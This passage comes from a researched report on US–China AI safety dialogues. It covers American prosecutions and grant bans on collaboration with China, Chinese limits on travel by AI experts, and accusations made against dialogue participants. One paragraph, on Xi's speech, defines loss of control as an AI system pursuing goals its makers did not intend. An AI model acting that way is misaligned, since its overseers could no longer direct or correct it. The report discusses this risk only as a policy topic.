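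The agreement on nuclear weapons is similar. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi made it, and those discussions may have made it easier to reach. Siddiqui and colleagues mention both the agreement and various Track II efforts, but do not claim that the efforts led to the agreement.

Two Chinese examples are more suggestive. In March 2024 the head of Zhipu AI signed the red lines statement, and in May his company joined the voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, although China's government did not join the main intergovernmental statement there. He may have learned something in Beijing, but a company that already cared about safety was also more likely to send its chief executive. The other example is a safety test from CAICT, the ministry think tank. The test first listed hazardous chemicals under "content security",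 and a later version renamed the category with a phrase that Siddiqui and colleagues translate as "bottom lines/red lines". CAICT staff later signed the Shanghai statement. However, Chinese officials use both terms for many kinds of limits, so the wording is weak evidence.

Xi has also spoken about losing control of AI, in a speech at the World AI Conference that appears to date from 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* calls it Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Chinese scientists at IDAIS had been raising the risk for years, some in front of senior officials. But contributors doubt that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean by losing control, which is that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's leading theory journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and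 power.

Verification is the only idea with a documented path from an IDAIS meeting into later work, and that path led to a research paper, not to a decision by either government. Bucknall and colleagues say they included verification in the paper partly because scientists had recommended it in Venice. Four of the group, including Bengio, had signed the Venice statement.

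## Suspicion of AI scientists who meet Chinese counterparts, 2018–2026

The American government has been investigating researchers with ties to China since 2018, and by 2026 the Chinese government was deciding which of its leading AI experts could go abroad. None of the best-known American prosecutions concerned a dialogue about AI, but American scientists who attend dialogues work under the same grant rules as their colleagues, and some critics now treat contact with Chinese AI experts as a form of Chinese influence.

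### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It also prosecuted academics, mostly for hiding Chinese jobs or money from the American agencies that funded them. In April 2021 the FBI's director told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open espionage cases tied to the Chinese government. By that September the department had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and won four convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). Prosecutors offered no evidence of espionage or theft in any of those four cases. Outside the universities, they had won convictions or guilty pleas in four of 16 cases of espionage and trade-secret theft.

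FBI agents first questioned Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2018. In 2020 prosecutors charged him with fraud for allegedly hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law cannot pay for joint work with Chinese institutions. They never charged him with spying. The university dismissed him. A jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021, and that September the judge acquitted Hu because there was no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. He returned to his office in February 2022, according to The China Project's *The China Initiative is dead, but its repercussions live on* (2022). Clearing his name had taken almost as long as Edward Condon's wait for a hearing from Congress.

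Some academics had concealed ties to China. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese ties and income. The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was weaker. Robitzski's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* reports that a jury convicted him on four counts, but a judge reversed three of them in September 2022. Tao had not disclosed a job at a Chinese university, but Thomas's *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (2022) explains that prosecutors could not show a scheme to cheat his employer or the funding agencies. An appeals court overturned the fourth conviction in 2024.

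On 23 February 2022 the Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" and set a stricter standard for prosecuting professors (Tucker 2022, *U.S. drops name of Trump's 'China Initiative' counter-espionage effort after criticism*). Carol Lam, a former federal prosecutor, had argued that the pressure to bring cases created "perverse incentives", according to Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage "Initiative" Brings Little Relief*.

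### Investigations and grant rules since 2022

The investigations continued under other names. At an online panel in June 2026, the lawyer Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a large increase in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that some of his clients' homes had been searched and that border officers had stopped other clients. Fisher defends people under investigation, so he is not a neutral judge of how common such investigations are. *重启"中国行动计划"？* (张, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Fisher also saw a shift from criminal charges to civil suits, cancelled visas and questioning at the border. An investigation without charges can do a researcher a lot of damage because there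 is no trial that could clear them.

Visa policy adds to the uncertainty. In 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Organisers choosing where to hold a dialogue have to consider whether their guests will get in, even though neither measure was aimed at senior scientists attending conferences.

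The House Select Committee on China is the main investigator in Congress. Over two years it has published several reports on federally funded research with Chinese organisations that the US government has blacklisted, some of which are connected to China's military (Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Lawmakers worry that China uses openly shared research to catch up with the American military (Associated Press' *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'*). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants to ban all federally funded collaboration with blacklisted organisations. The House version of the bill, introduced on 19 May 2026, has six co-sponsors, all Republicans (AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026)).

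Federal agencies have acted without waiting for the bill. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, announced a similar ban, following one at the Pentagon. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), sets out the terms. Nobody may spend NSF money on research with a listed organisation or its employees. Senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research support from one. They must certify that they comply, and a false certification could lead to a lawsuit and damages. The NSF planned to start enforcing the ban in the fiscal year beginning 1 October 2026.

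The lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories, according to an extract from *Science* in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. In early 2025 the Commerce Department blacklisted the Beijing Academy of AI, a partner in the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the statement there.

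Attending a dialogue is not research, so the ban probably does not stop an American professor from joining one with either organisation. But the NSF had not defined "collaboration", and Steptoe's lawyers advise universities to check joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. The ban could affect the joint verification work that Bucknall and colleagues recommend if an American used an NSF grant to do it with a listed partner. A cautious university lawyer might also advise against attending the dialogue.

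### How much collaboration has suffered

Research on these policies has mostly measured papers and grants, not attendance at meetings. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support, and by July 2021 at least 214 scientists had come under investigation, 90 per cent of them over links to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with Chinese co-authors with 78,000 who had worked only with people from other countries. After 2018 the first group published 2.1 per cent fewer papers relative to the second, and citations of its papers fell by 10.1 per cent. The decline began before the pandemic. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study were less willing to start new projects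 with China.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, used a similar method across the sciences and engineering. From 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year than comparable colleagues. Many changed research topics, which partly protected their funding, except for scientists of Asian descent and those early in their careers. The funding gap may not reflect more frequent rejections, because an earlier survey cited in the study found that some senior scientists had stopped applying for federal grants.

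In AI the evidence is less clear. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The number of joint American and Chinese papers grew, but by less than the two countries' overall volume of international work would predict. This gap had been widening since the 2000s, so the China Initiative cannot have started the trend. The two countries still work together a great deal in absolute terms. In AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans and has stayed ahead.

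*The Securitization of Science* (2026) casts doubt on the simple explanation that American rules frightened researchers away from joint work. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 27 subject areas between 2018 and 2025, whereas deterrence should have reduced joint work most in sensitive fields. The broad decline fits China's efforts to build up its own research. Security-related words also became rarer in the titles and abstracts of Chinese computer science papers while becoming more common worldwide, so some authors may simply be describing their work more cautiously.

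### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government restricts its own AI experts more directly. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Officials grew more worried about losing people and technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

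University researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies already faced such limits (정, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, 2026). On 15 September a new regulation also allowed exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

The restrictions are meant to protect technology, and there is no sign that dialogues prompted them, but they still affect who attends. Organisers can invite a company's chief scientist to London, but officials in Beijing may decide whether that person comes. Meetings are easier to hold in China, as with the nuclear scientists whose travel China restricted after 2013. The restrictions also make it harder for Chinese participants abroad to show that they are independent, since foreigners can reasonably assume that officials approved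 the trip.

### The charge of serving China

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chaired a public panel at the Capitol on the danger AI poses to human survival. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal spoke there. Xue Lan, who has signed several IDAIS statements, and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined online (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including Xue and Zeng, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

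Three weeks later, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) made the fullest version of the charge. The institute campaigns for American computing infrastructure, and its report called the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign" to slow the building of American data centres. The report's best evidence concerns the two men's positions. Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council, the country's cabinet, and chairs a government committee on AI governance. Both men have often written for Chinese state media or given them interviews, and in 2022 Zeng used one of President Xi's foreign policy slogans in an article for China Daily.

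This is better evidence than the Senate staff had against Pugwash in 1961, when they relied on favourable articles in communist newspapers. An American listening to Xue should know about his government post. But the institute overstates the evidence. It says that Xue criticised American chip restrictions on Chinese television less than three months before the panel, but by its own dates the gap was fourteen months. It also says he repeated this position at the Capitol, but the remarks it reports from the panel are not about chip restrictions. In them, Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation.

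China's conduct is also evidence against the idea that AI safety is a Chinese plan to slow America down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Beijing might still like America to slow down alone, but the limits proposed in the IDAIS statements are the same for both countries.

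The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a more careful criticism. It supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's goals tightly constrain Chinese scientists, and that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety includes things that freer societies would consider unsafe. For example, SCSP, an American think tank, notes that when China's minister of state security published an essay on the risks of AI, he began with threats to political stability, such as faked videos of leaders. SCSP also thinks that Chinese specialists in catastrophic risk have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. If so, what Chinese scientists honestly tell an American in a dialogue may be a poor guide to what Beijing will do.

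Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too. Former American officials made a case more likely to persuade a sceptic, arguing that AI safety talks give Washington valuable information about China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They meant talks between governments, but the argument also applies to unofficial talks if the participants report what they hear. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, also defends continuing such contacts during periods of rivalry.

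### The charge of serving companies or donors

Critics usually make this charge against the whole AI safety movement and only indirectly against dialogues. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that people who warn about AI are often paid to do so, and that some company heads want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour.

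Some facts about IDAIS fit the charge. Company employees have signed its statements, and a large company could afford the registration and audits proposed in those statements more easily than a small one. The organisers have not fully answered the question about donors. The Bitcoin Policy Institute attacks foreign billionaires for funding American activism, but its examples are groups opposed to data centres, such as Greenpeace. The Packard Foundation, the one donor to IDAIS whose grants are public, is American.

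The strongest reply is that the proposals would also make companies delay releases and spend far more on safety. A company might accept this to keep competitors out, but it would be an expensive method. Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm invests in AI companies that regulation could slow down. Readers of the statements should still treat a company employee's signature differently from an academic's.

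### The charge of belonging to one political camp

Pugwash's American critics associated it with the left, and Sanders made the Capitol panel easy to associate with the left too. He calls himself a democratic socialist, and a month before the panel he had introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* emphasised his politics as well as the guests' links to the Chinese government. The Bitcoin Policy Institute treated the panel and the bill as parts of one campaign. A Republican official who saw only this event could easily conclude that international AI safety was a progressive cause.

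Opinion on AI does not divide neatly along party lines. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the data centre bill as a gift to China. At the panel, Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who wants to restrain AI companies (Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026)). Tegmark helped to build that coalition, so he is not a neutral witness, but the list of signatories to his organisation's public appeal supports his description.

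### The superintelligence statement and access to governments

In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for it. Bannon signed, and so did Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who had all signed IDAIS statements, also signed.

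They combined private conversation with public advocacy, as Pugwash scientists had. The statement goes much further than IDAIS, because it would stop the work that leading AI companies say they are doing rather than regulate it. A company would have trouble presenting that as in its commercial interest. But an official who wanted AI to advance quickly might doubt whether a signatory could report fairly on Chinese views.

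So far there is no good evidence that signing the statement changed anyone's access to either government. Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025, according to Concordia AI, but that was three months before the statement. The two IDAIS sessions with senior Chinese officials also came before it. The next IDAIS meeting was in London, where nobody would expect such a session, so the lack of one is not evidence that signers lost access.

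Tegmark spoke at the U.S. Capitol six months after publishing the statement, and that May Sanders called on Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). But Sanders already agreed with the scientists and had no part in the negotiations. The White House and the Treasury were in charge of American policy, and it is not publicly known whether officials there became more or less willing to listen to any of the signatories.

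### Washington's own talks with Beijing

The administration that criticised Sanders's panel soon held its own talks with China. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. On 20 September Bessent, who had objected to Sanders's Chinese guests, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two sides proposed the incident alerts that Trump and Xi agreed to later that month (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). American officials also suggested that AI laboratories in both countries could "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

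Officials can fairly say that they speak for the country and the scientists do not. But this distinction makes it harder to argue that discussing AI safety with Chinese experts is disloyal in itself.

Trump opposed regulation, however. Before Xi's visit that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. An American scientist who discusses testing or accident reports with Chinese colleagues is therefore close to official policy, while one who signs a call to ban superintelligence openly opposes it. But the research rules restrict even work on testing. Once the NSF ban takes effect, an American could discuss a safety test with a researcher from the Beijing Academy of AI, but would probably break the rules by using an NSF grant to run the test together.
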